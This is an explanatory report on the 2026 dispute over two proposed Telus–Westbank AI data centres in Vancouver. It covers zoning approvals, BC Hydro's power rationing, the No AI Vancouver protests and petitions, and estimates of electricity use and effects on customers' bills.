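# The July 2026 Vancouver protest against proposed AI data centres, and the dispute behind it

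## What was proposed in May 2026, and who had the power to decide

On Sunday 26 July 2026, a residents' group, No AI Vancouver, called its third large protest against two AI data centres planned for Vancouver, British Columbia. The telecommunications company Telus and the property developer Westbank had announced the projects in May. By early December, Telus had left both projects, Westbank was promising to continue with an unnamed partner, and voters had elected a new city council. The city had still not decided on the site in the Mount Pleasant neighbourhood. In late November, *Council attempts to tackle the many unknowns of Vancouver’s looming AI data centres* (Dellplain, 2026) reported that another round of public consultation on that site was approaching.

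### AI data centres, GPUs and megawatts

A data centre is a building full of computers that run around the clock, mostly storing information and sending it over the internet. *Alberta's AI data centres*, by the Government of Alberta, lists emails, backed-up photos and medical records as things people already keep there.

An AI data centre does a different job with different chips. It holds thousands of graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. GPUs do a great many simple calculations at once, and AI models need exactly that. Operators link the chips so that they work together as one very large computer. Customers then use it to train a new model or to run an existing one. (Telus calls its version an "AI factory".)

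The difference that matters to a neighbour or an electricity company is power use. Racks of GPUs use far more electricity per square metre than ordinary storage servers, and nearly all of it turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Daily Hive's *Telus no longer a partner in Westbank's two Vancouver AI data centre projects* (2026) explains that power and cooling largely determine how much equipment a building can run. The industry therefore measures the size of data centres in megawatts (MW) rather than floor space. A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, so a building that draws 26 MW continuously uses 624 megawatt-hours a day.

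Opponents often call the Vancouver projects "hyperscale", a word with no fixed meaning. Vancity Lookout (2026) cites a threshold of 50 MW, from a toolkit by the advocacy group the Council of Canadians, and equates that with the electricity for about 37,500 homes. The downtown project would exceed that threshold at full size, but the Mount Pleasant project would not. City councillor Lucy Maloney's motion to council, *Addressing the Risks of Digital Infrastructure* (2026), uses the word for large centres designed for AI, without specifying a size in megawatts.

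### The announcement of 11 May

Telus opened an AI data centre in Rimouski, Quebec, in September 2025 and said customers had since taken all of its capacity. On 11 May 2026 its chief executive, Darren Entwistle, announced three more in British Columbia alongside Evan Solomon, the federal minister for artificial intelligence. Telus would expand its existing data centre in Kamloops, a city in the interior of the province, and develop two new ones in Vancouver with Westbank. Telus (2026) said the three sites would have more than 60,000 GPUs in total. The company had secured 85 MW from BC Hydro, the provincial electricity utility, and expected to pass 150 MW by 2032. It also forecast about $9 billion in economic value for the province.

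The stated purpose was "sovereign" AI, meaning computing that stays in Canada under Canadian law, so that companies and public bodies would not have to send their data abroad. Ravi Kahlon, the provincial minister of jobs, and Ken Sim, Vancouver's mayor, both spoke in favour. The city council had not yet voted on the Mount Pleasant site.

Telus also gave figures for each site. BetaKit's *“Steel, concrete, and code”* and Phan Nay's *Got Questions About AI Data Centres in Vancouver?* (2026) both include them.

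| Site | GPUs at full size | Peak power | Planned opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kamloops (expansion) | 12,500 | 25 MW | Late 2026 |
| Mount Pleasant | 13,000 | 26 MW | End of 2026, growing through 2028 |
| Downtown Vancouver | 50,000 | 100 MW | 2029 |
| All three | 75,500 | 151 MW | Full size by 2032 |

These numbers are consistent. Every site works out to 2 kilowatts per GPU, and the total matches the "over 150 MW" in the announcement. "Over 60,000 GPUs" is a loose but correct description of 75,500.

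*Telus pulls out of two planned Vancouver AI data centres* (Galea and Castaldo, 2026), in the Globe and Mail, gave different figures of 63,000 chips and up to 163 MW for the two Vancouver sites alone. The chip count is right (13,000 plus 50,000), but the power figure is wrong. The two sites total 126 MW, and no combination of Telus's site figures adds up to 163 MW. The more sensible figures are about 126 MW for Vancouver and about 151 MW for the whole cluster. Both assume the sites are built to full size, and most of that capacity is years away.

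### The Mount Pleasant building

Westbank calls this building M3. It stands at 111 East 5th Avenue and 2060 Quebec Street, among low commercial and industrial buildings in a neighbourhood of more than 30,000 people. For over a decade it housed part of the headquarters of Hootsuite, a social media software company. The Tyee (2026) reported that Westbank was the applicant and Telus the intended operator. Westbank filed its application in September 2025, eight months before the announcement. It wanted to convert the office floors and two levels of underground parking to house computers and their supporting equipment, and to put a café at street level.

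Sources disagree on the building's height. Daily Hive's *Telus to build massive AI data centres at two Westbank properties in Vancouver* (2026) calls it a six-storey building from 1977. The City of Vancouver's *CD-1 Rezoning* (2026), the planners' report to council on the application, describes three storeys above ground and two below. The planners' count is the one to use because it comes from their review of the application. Daily Hive also describes an older Westbank plan, since dropped, to add three office floors on top of the existing structure, which may be where the six comes from.

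The floor area is less settled than the height. Westbank asked for a floor space ratio of 3.0, meaning a total floor area three times the area of the lot, or about 8,300 square metres. The planners, who had not received detailed floor plans, estimated that the ratio could be as high as 4.2, or about 11,600 square metres. The gap arises mainly because the city counts a basement full of servers as floor area but does not count underground parking. Nobody proposed to make the building bigger. If the project needed more than 3.0, Westbank would have to ask for another zoning change.

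Telus put M3's electricity load at 26 MW, but the planners note that the rezoning application lists an expected load of "up to 40 MW". At Telus's ratio of 2 kilowatts per GPU, 40 MW would run about 20,000 GPUs, 50% more than the company announced. The draft by-law for the site limits height and floor area but not power, so the rezoning alone would not hold the operator to 26 MW.

A Westbank spokesperson told BetaKit that M3 already contained a data centre, which the project would upgrade. This appears to conflict with the planners' report, which describes offices and parking and notes that the existing zoning does not allow data centres.

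### The downtown building

The downtown site, 150 West Georgia Street, is next to the BC Place stadium and on top of a steam plant. Creative Energy, a private utility, runs the plant and heats more than 200 downtown buildings through 14 kilometres of underground pipe. Telus and Westbank planned to build a ten-storey data centre of about 400,000 square feet above the plant and supply the plant with the data centre's waste heat.

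The City of Vancouver's *CD-1 Rezoning* (2020) covers Westbank's application for a 17-storey office building on this land, which council approved that October. Demand for offices then fell, and Westbank moved to a 48-storey concept with a hotel, homes and a data centre in the lower floors. By early 2026 it was proposing only a data centre. Construction of the underground shell for the new steam plant had begun on the site in 2023, well before the protests.

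Allied Properties, a real estate investment trust, had lent Westbank money for the project and expected about $125 million back in December 2026, according to Daily Hive's *10-storey, artificial intelligence-focused data centre pivot*. Allied and Westbank hoped to sell a large part of the site to a Canadian operator to help repay the loan. Allied also disclosed that BC Hydro had committed 39 MW of power to the site, with a clear path to 50 MW and the potential to reach 100 MW. The 100 MW in Telus's announcement was therefore a goal, and well under half of it had been committed.

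### Ottawa and the province

The federal government's role was to set strategy and possibly provide funding. Its programme for large "sovereign" data centres took proposals from 15 January to 15 February 2026 and drew about 160. The first one Solomon announced was Telus's. The federal news release is much more cautious than the speeches. In it, the Government of Canada (2026) describes non-binding memoranda of understanding with promising applicants and says it had not yet committed or paid out any funding. Galea and Castaldo report that Telus signed such a memorandum and that its terms were still open six months later.

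The federal industry department told The Tyee that it had committed $925.6 million to large-scale AI infrastructure. Telus had none of that money in May. The government had also allowed the Canada Infrastructure Bank to invest in data centres. Solomon's office said that any support would depend on "clear public value", and its criteria included a credible energy plan and Indigenous participation.

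In 2025 the British Columbia government changed the law so that it could limit how much electricity data centres get, set their rates, or stop utilities from serving them at all. In January 2026 the province and BC Hydro opened a competition for 400 MW, to be shared among AI and other data centres over two years. Telus did not have to compete for its first 85 MW because it already had an agreement. Anything beyond that would go through the competition, and a BC Hydro spokesperson told Phan Nay that the extra power was "not guaranteed". By Telus's own figures, the province and BC Hydro could therefore grant or refuse about 66 of the 151 MW.

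### The city and its council

The city controls land use through zoning. A developer who wants to use a building in a way the zoning forbids must apply for a rezoning. City planners review the application and send council a report with a recommendation. Council can hold a public hearing, where anyone may speak, before it votes. A vote in favour is only approval "in principle", and the owner must meet a list of conditions before council enacts the by-law that changes the zoning. The owner then needs a development permit from the Director of Planning (a city official) or the Development Permit Board, as well as a building permit.

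Most of the council that faced these projects in the summer of 2026 had been elected in October 2022. The centre-right ABC Vancouver won the mayor's office for Sim and seven of the ten council seats in that election. The Greens won two and the centre-left OneCity won one. A by-election in April 2025 brought in Maloney for OneCity and Sean Orr for the left-wing Coalition of Progressive Electors (COPE), and left the Greens with one seat.

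The parties differed on technology in general. In July 2026, ABC councillor Mike Klassen proposed that the city work towards a physical hub for tech companies, and only Maloney and Orr voted against it (Dellplain, 2026, *Vancouver’s AI Data Centre Divide Deepens*).

### Why Mount Pleasant needed a rezoning

M3 stands on land zoned I-1A, a light industrial zoning whose permitted uses do not include data centres. Westbank therefore asked for a "comprehensive development" zoning, which is a set of rules that council writes for a single site. It wanted to add "bulk data storage" as a use, which the city's by-law defines as a "wholly enclosed building for the storage of information on operating data servers". The definition predates the AI boom (planners were already quoting it in 2023) and does not distinguish between a building that stores files and one that trains AI models.

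This affected what residents could learn. The city told Vancity Lookout that it used the term because it was the established category, and that details such as electricity demand, cooling and noise normally come up later, at the permit stage. A resident who read the notice for M3 would have seen an application for data storage and a café. The city's explanation is a fair account of how zoning works, but this process also means that the public comments before it has those details, at the stage when council has the most power.

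Other data centre proposals in Vancouver have not needed a council vote. The City of Vancouver's *3448 Cornett Rd* page records that the Director of Planning approved a three-storey bulk data storage building there, and that the permit was issued on 25 February 2026. Another applicant is seeking a permit to convert bakery production space into a data centre under the site's existing industrial zoning, according to the City's *3438 Lougheed Hwy (DP-2026-00565) development application*. Council might never have voted on M3 if its site had similar zoning.

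Even for M3, the planners advised that provincial law did not require a public hearing, because the project was consistent with the city's official development plan. They recommended a hearing anyway, citing the amount of public input, and they recommended approval. They also attached a condition that could stop the project after a vote in favour. Council could not enact the by-law until Westbank showed the city's head of engineering a workable way to deliver the building's waste heat to the city-owned heating network.

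### What approval the downtown site had

BetaKit reported in May that, according to Telus documents, the downtown project already had the municipal approval it needed. That was roughly true of the proposed use, but the building still needed municipal approval.

In 2023 Creative Energy asked the city to add bulk data storage to the permitted uses on the site. In the City of Vancouver's *CD-1 (818) Text Amendment* (2023), planners reasoned that data storage normally belongs in industrial areas but made sense here because the steam plant could use the heat. The city mailed 3,638 notices and got six responses, five in favour and one mixed. The City of Vancouver's *Public Hearing Minutes* (2023) show that nobody came to speak on 28 September and the councillors present approved the change in principle with no votes against.

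After approval in principle, the by-law could not be enacted until Creative Energy had paid the city $295,425 towards childcare or affordable housing and settled an agreement on public art. Later documents suggest that zoning was no longer an obstacle at 150 West Georgia. In her July 2026 motion, Maloney asked for new safeguards before the "rezoning" of M3 and the "permitting approval" of 150 West Georgia, and in November Galea and Castaldo wrote that only one of the two sites was still subject to rezoning.

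In 2023, council approved data storage inside the 17-storey building. Daily Hive's *Telus-Westbank AI data centre decision punted until after Vancouver election* (2026) reported on 23 July that Westbank had not yet filed an application for the ten-storey replacement. The new design would fit easily within the floor area that council had allowed, about 638,000 square feet. But the 2023 decision let the Director of Planning accept only "minor alterations" to the approved design, and replacing an office tower with a purpose-built data centre is hard to call minor. Council would then probably have to approve the new design. The project would draw about four times as much power as M3, but council would be voting on the shape of the building, because the use of the land was already settled.

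## The first two protests, May and June 2026

Opposition to the projects began within two days of the announcement. On 13 May, at the Web Summit technology conference in Vancouver, Emily Lowan called for a moratorium (a temporary halt) on building AI data centres in British Columbia. Lowan leads the BC Green Party, a provincial party separate from the Greens on Vancouver's council. In the BC Greens' *Emily Lowan Calls for Moratorium on AI Data Centres* (2026), she argued that the province was already short of water and power, and that droughts were forcing BC Hydro to import coal-fired electricity from the United States. She also doubted that Telus could keep Canadian data safe, saying the company had lost a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of user data and moved another 14 petabytes to Google's cloud service.

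Lowan called the government's approach "build-first, regulate-later" and wanted construction to stop until the environmental, health and data risks were understood and regulated. She set no date and did not list the rules she wanted. Her demand was much wider than the powers over data centres that British Columbia had given itself in 2025, which concerned electricity.

Solomon Yi-Kieran, a city council candidate for COPE, later told The Martlet, the University of Victoria's student newspaper, that COPE was the first party to call for a moratorium. It may have been the first municipal party to do so, but the Greens probably called for one earlier.

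### How No AI Vancouver started

Torin LaRocque, an 18-year-old student, had been following disputes over data centres in the United States when he learned that Telus planned two in his own city. He had never been to a protest. He and a friend, Mary Easton, put up posters and advertised a march on Instagram under the name no.ai.vancouver. Lowan thought they had organized it with about a week's notice, which is consistent with the march taking place twelve days after the announcement.

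Other organisers soon joined, including Guerric Haché, 36, who gave many of the group's later interviews, and Alex Carson. On 8 July, Carson spoke to more than 100 people at the Russian Hall in East Vancouver, in a room hung with posters of Stephanie Allen, COPE's candidate for mayor. LaRocque said the team had 300 to 400 people by late August, but it is unclear how many of them worked for the group regularly.

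COPE was close to the group from the start, and its candidates spoke or were listed as speakers at both marches. But Haché described the supporters as politically diverse, and Carson told the Russian Hall audience that people "across the political spectrum" saw AI as a threat.

### The march of 23 May

Daily Hive's *Massive protest march against Vancouver AI data centres to impact weekend traffic* (2026) described the plan for Saturday 23 May. People would make posters at Victory Square in the morning, meet at Waterfront Station at 1 p.m., and march down Granville Street and over the bridge to Granville Island. They did that and then continued to City Hall. LaRocque, Lowan and Yi-Kieran gave speeches there, according to Daily Hive's *Huge protest against Vancouver AI data centres sparks response from Telus* (2026).

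Metro Vancouver, the regional authority that supplies the city's water, had banned lawn watering on 1 May, and protesters repeatedly brought up water. LaRocque asked why the government should give so much of it to "giant corporations" when residents had to cut back. The North Star's *Protesters oppose new data centres in Vancouver* (2026) also reported worries about jobs, surveillance and a decline in human creativity, and chants of "Fund people not AI", "AI sucks" and "Evict Ken Sim". James Choi, a recent college graduate, expected AI to eliminate entry-level jobs and constant noise from the Mount Pleasant data centre to make its neighbours miserable.

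COPE councillor Sean Orr marched too, but he was more cautious than most of the crowd. According to CP24's *Hundreds march in opposition to AI data centres in Vancouver* (2026), he doubted that data centres were the best use of scarce land in a dense city. But he said he wanted to avoid a "kneejerk reaction" and acknowledged that the Vancouver projects differed from the much larger American ones.

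### Telus's reply

Telus contacted Daily Hive within hours of the march with a statement that became the company's main public answer to the protesters. A representative began by calling the investment "a critical national asset – for Canadians, by Canadians", repeating Telus's $9 billion economic forecast, and saying the project would protect the country's most sensitive data.

The rest was about the environment. Canada, the company argued, should lead in AI "without compromising on its climate leadership", and the Vancouver buildings would be the most sustainable sovereign AI data centres in the world. It made these specific claims:

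- BC Hydro would supply the power, 98% of it renewable.
- The data centres would be 80% more energy-efficient than a traditional data centre.
- A closed-loop liquid cooling system, which reuses its water, would cut water use by 90%, saving an estimated 300 million litres a year.
- The buildings would capture their waste heat and feed it into the city's heating network in Mount Pleasant and Creative Energy's network downtown. Telus put this at enough heat for 150,000 homes across Metro Vancouver, and described it as "using every electron twice".

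In its own statement, Telus gave the 90% figure for water and the 80% figure for energy efficiency. LaRocque had quoted the company as promising 90% less energy, and CP24 reported a water saving of up to 80%.

Telus took the environmental complaints seriously in its reply and gave figures that people could check later. But the savings it cited were all relative to a traditional data centre, while LaRocque was asking why the city should supply any extra water during a shortage. BTW Media's *Hundreds march against Telus AI data centres in Vancouver*, a trade briefing on the second march, likewise notes that a data centre that needs less water than its competitors still adds to demand. Telus did not address noise, jobs, the lack of consultation or the call for a moratorium. It added little afterwards. Daily Hive printed parts of the same statement again before the June march, and Telus did not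 answer Phan Nay's request for comment for *Vancouver’s Growing Anti-AI Movement* (2026).

### The march of 27 June

No AI Vancouver had set the date of its second march by 25 May. The organisers first planned to start at Waterfront Station again and pass the downtown site at 150 West Georgia, but later moved the start to the Vancouver Art Gallery. On Saturday 27 June, the crowd walked from there over the Cambie Bridge to City Hall.

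Daily Hive's *Protest march to stop Vancouver AI data centres to impact weekend traffic* listed Lowan, Yi-Kieran, Allen and Eddy Pedreira, a digital artist and president of the Canadian Animation Guild, among the speakers. Pedreira's inclusion reflected a change in the group's message. Its press release for this march began with copyright, accusing AI companies of "blatant theft" of work by artists, writers and filmmakers, before turning to electricity and water. Vancouver has a large film and animation industry, so the copyright complaint was a local economic one as well as a moral one.

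BTW Media reported that the marchers wanted Telus and the federal government to halt their partnership. LaRocque demanded that construction stop until people better understood the long-term effects on the environment, the electricity supply and public finances. Many marchers were also angry about how the decision had been made. Haché told Vancity Lookout that they felt the projects had been imposed on them. One Mount Pleasant resident learned of the rezoning from a city sign and thought the two-week comment period earlier in the year was far too short. She works in tech and would not give her name because she feared employers would punish public criticism of AI.

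Telus's promises had not persuaded Chuck Wright, who lives two blocks from the Mount Pleasant site and marched with his partner. He told Phan Nay he was still worried about water and electricity, and also about jobs.

Neither the province nor Ottawa changed course. BTW Media reported that Premier David Eby agreed water was a concern but said rules were in place for future data centres. Taleeb Noormohamed, a Vancouver MP and parliamentary secretary to the federal AI minister, told The Tyee that month that "data centres are getting built." He argued that Canadian businesses needed the computing power to grow and that researchers needed it to protect their intellectual property. He also said the Vancouver projects had to meet a high environmental standard.

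### How many people came

Haché gave the organisers' estimates for both marches in Daily Hive's *Huge protest rally against Vancouver AI data centres happening this weekend* (23 July 2026). The estimates appear below beside the press figures.

| Who gave the figure | 23 May | 27 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI Vancouver (Haché) | 500 to 700 | 1,000 to 1,200 |
| Phan Nay | About 500 | Nearly 1,000 |
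| Daily Hive, without saying whose estimate it was | 750 | None |
| Vancity Lookout | More than 500 | None |
| CP24 | "In the hundreds" | None |
| BTW Media | None | "Hundreds" |

The news reports give no police count for either march, although police told Daily Hive before the first one that officers would monitor it. Some of the press figures may have come from the organisers. Still, the organisers' numbers are only a little higher than Phan Nay's, and for May they are lower than Daily Hive's. A reasonable estimate seems to be about 500 to 750 people in May and roughly 1,000 in June. The crowd nearly doubled in five weeks on either Haché's figures or Phan Nay's.

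### The petition

No AI Vancouver also promoted a Change.org petition, *STOP the Vancouver AI Data Centre from being built*, which asks the city and the province to stop the project. Its central argument is that a data centre would use 55,000 to 70,000 litres of water a day while residents face fines for watering their gardens.

That estimate is not inflated, since Telus's own figures work out at roughly 90,000 litres a day for the Vancouver data centres at full size. Other campaign material was much less accurate. What's On Queer BC's *Say ‘No’ to AI Data Centres in Vancouver*, a call to join the June march, said the data centres would need millions of litres a day.

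The petition had just over 1,400 signatures on 22 May, the day before the first march. Three days later Grace Barrett, who lives in nearby Surrey, wrote to the signers. In that message, *STAGE TWO*, Barrett (2026) put the number at more than 6,500 and urged them to write to their members of the provincial legislature. If both counts are right, most of those people signed around the weekend of the march. The total was close to 14,000 by 22 June and over 17,000 by 23 July, so growth had slowed a lot. COPE ran a separate petition for a moratorium, which had more than 8,000 signatures by 10 July. Many people probably signed both petitions, so the two totals cannot be added together.

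Anyone can sign a Change.org petition from anywhere, so the 17,000 signatures don't show how many Vancouver residents supported it. Surveys are a better guide to how common the underlying views were. *‘We Want a Role’* (Phan Nay, 2026) cites a Simon Fraser University survey of 1,000 British Columbians in which 65% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, up from 56% in 2024. An Angus Reid poll found that 68% of Canadians would oppose a large AI data centre near their home. These results suggest that the marchers' unease was widespread, though neither question was specifically about the Telus projects.

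### What the opponents wanted

The marchers agreed that nobody should build these two data centres now, but they disagreed about what, if anything, would make one acceptable.

LaRocque took the most absolute position at the first march. "We should just not have any data centres in Canada, period," he told CBC News, a remark repeated in iPhone in Canada's *New Telus AI Data Centres Are Sparking Protests in Vancouver*. Taken literally, that would rule out even the data centres that already store Canadians' emails and medical records. By late June he was asking only for a halt until the effects were better understood. That later demand better reflects what the group wanted, because Haché expressed much the same view in July. Haché wanted the city to pause "hyperscale" projects until it had rules to manage their impact, give the public a say and make sure the community benefited.

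Lowan and COPE also wanted a pause. COPE's Yi-Kieran said it should last until every level of government had rules to protect the environment, privacy, jobs and household bills. Three governments would have to act before construction could resume, which could easily take years.

Other people objected to AI itself. "I hate AI," a marcher named Kiana told Phan Nay in June. "There's nothing good about it." Carson called the technology a threat to "our very humanity". Pedreira, who had fought for protections against AI at work, told the Russian Hall audience that workers could stop it. No cooling system or noise limit would address these objections, which were about what the computers would be used for.

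Some neighbours objected specifically to the location. Cheryl Cameron, who lives two blocks east of the Mount Pleasant site, could not see why the data centre had to be in such a densely populated area, and might not have minded one in an industrial district. She relies on open windows to keep her apartment cool and worried about fan noise and extra heat.

Kris Krüg, who runs a network for the local AI industry, shared the complaint about consultation but did not oppose the projects. He uses AI in his creative work and thinks Canada needs the infrastructure. But he told Phan Nay that the public deserved a chance to bargain over it, "not just a comment box on a website somewhere".

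A moratorium suited nearly all of the opponents, because those who wanted better rules could treat it as time to write them and those who wanted no AI at all could hope it would never end. Their difference would matter only if governments wrote the rules and a company met them.

### Protests in other Canadian cities

The June march was part of a national day of action. The Council of Canadians had invited communities to hold their own protests on 27 June. The council's online event, *From the ground up*, brought LaRocque together with organisers from Alberta, Ontario and New Brunswick and offered a toolkit for opposing data centres.

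Haché said that groups in 13 other cities across five provinces took part, a count that comes from the organisers. Vancity Lookout lists Calgary, Red Deer, Edmonton and Regina among them, and PSAC Ontario's union notice *DATA AI centres don’t grow in Ontario* advertised an event outside Hamilton's city hall.

The projects in these places varied widely. In Regina, people were protesting against a 300 MW data centre, about three times the size of Vancouver's downtown project, that the telecommunications company Bell wanted to build just outside the city. In Olds, a small town in Alberta, Kayla Piccinin lives about 130 metres from the site of a proposed data centre with its own 1.4 GW gas plant. Vancouver's projects were smaller and would run mainly on hydroelectricity, so the arguments about air pollution and gas did not apply well there, but the complaint about process did. Anne Pasek, who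 studies data centres at Trent University in Ontario, described a "country-wide democratic gap", in which communities lack the information and time to weigh up what developers are proposing.

The local groups also copied each other's methods. In Hamilton, Ontario, the health journalist Nick Tsergas had built a website about the local dispute and ordered a thousand stickers with QR codes linking to it. The site tracked each municipal election candidate's position on regulating data centres. Some candidates then told him their thinking had changed and asked him to update their entries.

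By early July, campaigns in about a dozen cities were using Tsergas's site, according to The Breach, an outlet that is sympathetic to the movement and has the head of the Council of Canadians on its board. Organisers also shared a group chat, though their views on AI differed. Tsergas told The Breach that he had no problem with the technology and only wanted data centres to be regulated. Cameron Caughlin, an art student who co-founded the group Alberta Anti AI, thought that using generative AI created the excuse for building more data centres.

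## Electricity: how much the data centres would use and who would pay

Opponents said the data centres would strain BC Hydro's grid and leave other customers with the cost. Emily Lowan predicted "higher energy bills for working families and even more strain on our grid" (Fishman, 2026, *AI data centers are coming to Vancouver*). Energy use was also among the concerns in the roughly 579 submissions the City of Vancouver received about the Mount Pleasant site.

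### The size of the load

If M3, the Mount Pleasant building, drew 26 MW for all 8,760 hours of the year, it would use about 228 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 228 million kilowatt-hours. According to Campbell River Mirror's *Responses to BC Hydro’s latest call for power include 13 wind projects* (2026), BC Hydro equates 5,000 GWh a year with 500,000 homes, or 10,000 kilowatt-hours per home. At that rate, M3 would use as much electricity as about 23,000 homes.

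Data centres rarely run at their peak all year, so the last column of the table assumes, for illustration, an average load of 70% of peak.

| Load | Energy at full load | Homes at full load | Homes at 70% load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M3 as Telus described it, 26 MW | 228 GWh | 23,000 | 16,000 |
| M3 at the 40 MW in the rezoning application | 350 GWh | 35,000 | 25,000 |
| Power Telus said it had secured, 85 MW | 745 GWh | 74,000 | 52,000 |
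| All three sites at full size, 150 MW | 1,314 GWh | 131,000 | 92,000 |

(The Council of Canadians' toolkit equates 50 MW with 37,500 homes. It must assume that a home uses about 11,700 kilowatt-hours a year. With BC Hydro's figure, the answer is nearly 44,000.)

Counting homes is a fair way to compare energy use over a year, but it is misleading about peak demand. Demand in British Columbia peaks on cold winter evenings, when people turn on heaters and ovens. A data centre draws about the same power at all hours, so 23,000 homes would add much more to that peak than M3 would. M3's whole load would be at one site, though, so the local cables and substation have to be able to carry it, which BC Hydro assesses project by project.

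Comparing the data centres' demand with new supply better shows the strain on the province as a whole. In May 2026, two days after Telus's announcement, BC Hydro announced the results of its latest competition for new power. CanREA's *British Columbia accelerates clean electricity growth* (2026), a statement by the renewable energy industry's association, put the new supply at about 3,500 GWh a year by October 2033. M3 would use 6 or 7% of that at full load, and all three sites together would use nearly 38%. Telus also wanted the power before that date, with M3 opening in 2026 and the whole cluster reaching full size by 2032.

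A single 26 MW building would put little strain on a provincial grid. The protesters have a stronger case about the cluster, and the strongest about AI data centres in general, because the province has offered the industry up to 400 MW. Data centres drawing the full 400 MW all year would use about 3,500 GWh, as much as the entire new supply.

### How British Columbia rations power to data centres

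The provincial government was worried about data centres' electricity use before the protest. BC Hydro normally has to serve any customer that meets its conditions. Bill 31, the 2025 law that gave the province power over data centres' electricity, made an exception for data centres and for plants that produce hydrogen for export. The Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* (2026) says the reason is that these industries often want large amounts of power quickly while offering "limited" benefits compared with electrifying mining, oil and gas.

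BC Hydro's framework divides the 400 MW on offer into 300 MW for AI data centres and 100 MW for conventional ones. Vancouver's zoning category of "bulk data storage" does not make this distinction. Any data centre project of 10 MW or more has to compete for a share, unless it was already well advanced. Mines, sawmills and gas export terminals do not have to compete.

Under BC Hydro's *Request for Applications* (2026), AI projects can also use any of the storage projects' allocation that is left over, and BC Hydro can cut either allocation at any time.

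BC Hydro calls the competition a "call for demand". BC Hydro's *2026 Call for Demand* (2026), a presentation for applicants, lists the criteria and their weights:

| Criterion | Weight | What counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost-effectiveness for BC Hydro | 30% | Cost of service, revenue, willingness to cut load |
| Data sovereignty | 30% | Where the company was formed, foreign control and access |
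| Economic and community benefits | 20% | Jobs, training, brownfield sites, regions that have lost industry |
| First Nations benefits | 10% | Ownership, jobs, contracts, letters of support |
| Environment | 10% | Efficient use of power and water, readiness to recover heat |

A Canadian company promising sovereign computing should do well on these criteria, but it would have trouble showing that a site in central Vancouver is in a region hurt by industrial decline.

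To protect other customers, applicants must also bid at least 10% above BC Hydro's standard rate for large users and accept "curtailment", which means cutting their consumption without compensation when BC Hydro tells them to. The minimum is a cut of a tenth of the load, 36 times a year, for a total of 144 hours. At that minimum, a 100 MW data centre would give up 10 MW for 144 hours, or less than 0.2% of its annual energy. This can still help if BC Hydro uses those hours when the grid is short of power.

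A project can win the competition and still not get electricity. BC Hydro's *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026) explains that winners earn only the right to continue through the normal connection process. BC Hydro also studies each request as a whole, so a company that asks for 50 MW cannot win 30 MW.

### Where Telus's 85 MW fits in

Telus did not have to compete for its first 85 MW because it already had an agreement with BC Hydro. The Government of British Columbia (2026) said in January that projects could continue under the old process if they had a signed facilities study agreement or, for those connecting to the local distribution network, had paid a design deposit. BC Hydro set 1 February 2026 as the cut-off. BC Hydro would not say whether Telus's and Bell's projects would be treated separately from the call, replying when asked that it does not comment on particular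 projects.

The exemption matters for bills because an exempt project would apparently avoid the 10% premium and the compulsory cuts, which are conditions of the competition. BC Hydro also told applicants that none of the 400 MW was already committed, so exempt power comes on top of that amount. The province's safeguards would then cover Telus's later expansion but not its first 85 MW, the part most likely to be built.

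Telus never published how it divided the 85 MW among its sites, but the known figures for three sites add up to exactly that total. Allied Properties, Westbank's lender, disclosed that BC Hydro had committed 39 MW to the downtown site. M3 needed 26 MW. In November, Daily Hive reported that Telus was expanding Kamloops to 20 MW, rather than the 25 MW it had announced in May. The match could be a coincidence, but if this is the real split, 65 MW was meant for the two buildings that Telus has since left. Westbank's new partner might then hope to use that power, though BC Hydro has not said publicly whether the partner could.

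To get the remaining 65 MW or so, Telus or Westbank would have had to apply to the competition by 9 March 2026, two months before Telus's announcement, or wait for the next round, which BC Hydro expects in early 2028. BC Hydro's *Emerging industries connections* gives mid-September as the target for telling applicants the outcome. BC Hydro does not name applicants and says it will keep individual bids private, so the public may never learn what a winning data centre agreed to pay.

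### Data centres in the October campaign

The rules became an issue again in the provincial election campaign of October 2026. The Canadian Press' *B.C. election campaign* (2026) listed data centres, jobs and royalties among the subjects parties were discussing on the second weekend of the month. By then the New Democratic Party (NDP), which had passed Bill 31, had offered new policies on AI data centres. In The Canadian Press' *BC Greens say public must have a say* (2026), Lowan said those policies did not go far enough and that the public should help decide whether projects get approval. None of these proposals changed BC Hydro's rules by itself. The regulation under Bill 31 covers three years of allocations, two in the current round and one more from 2028, so a government that wanted different limits before then would have to amend it. The Greens' moratorium would also have to deal with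 the exempt projects, which the existing limits do not cover.

### How a data centre can change other people's bills

A large new customer can raise or lower everyone else's bills, depending on whether it pays less or more than it costs to serve.

The first cost is connecting the data centre to the grid, which may require BC Hydro to build or enlarge a substation and run new cables. If the data centre pays for all of this, other customers are unaffected. If BC Hydro pays for some of it, that amount is added to the costs all customers cover through their rates, and the data centre has to repay it gradually through its bills. The competition partly accounts for this. BC Hydro estimates the cost of upgrades for each shortlisted project, and a project that needs expensive upgrades loses points unless the applicant offers a higher price or deeper cuts in consumption.

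BC Hydro also risks building for a customer who leaves. Applicants have to put up security of $25,000 per megawatt, or $2.5 million for a 100 MW project. BC Hydro returns the security when the project starts receiving power, so it offers no protection if the operator closes five years later. Telus left the Vancouver projects six months after announcing them, which suggests the risk exists even with a large, well-known company.

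BC Hydro gets most of its electricity from dams, many of them decades old and cheap to run. Power from new wind and solar farms generally costs more per kilowatt-hour. Customers pay rates based on the average cost of the whole system, so when BC Hydro has to buy more of this costlier power to supply a data centre, the average rises for everyone.

The data centre's payments can offset this. Large industrial users pay less per kilowatt-hour than households, partly because they take power at high voltage and use it steadily, which makes them cheaper to serve. Even at this lower rate, a data centre might pay more than the extra cost of supplying it. The surplus would help pay for dams and power lines that BC Hydro has to maintain anyway, so other customers' bills would be slightly lower than they would otherwise be. The 10% premium makes this more likely, but it is not enough if new power costs,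 say, 30% more than the industrial rate.

This works best when a utility has power to spare, because serving one more customer then costs little beyond the lost export sales. British Columbia is not in that position now, so the hopeful version of the argument is weaker there. *BC Hydro scales back clean electricity reporting* (Waters, 2026) describes the province as facing a "supply crunch", and BC Hydro has been buying new supply for future years.

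As a rough calculation, if serving the data centres cost BC Hydro one cent per kilowatt-hour more than they paid, with all costs included, the shortfall for M3 at full load would be about $2.3 million a year. BC Hydro serves more than four million people, so that is less than 60 cents per person. The shortfall would be about $13 million for the 150 MW cluster, or a little over $3 per person, and about $9 per person for the full 400 MW. A gap of five cents would make each figure five times larger. If the data centres instead paid one cent more than their cost, other customers' bills would fall by the same amounts.

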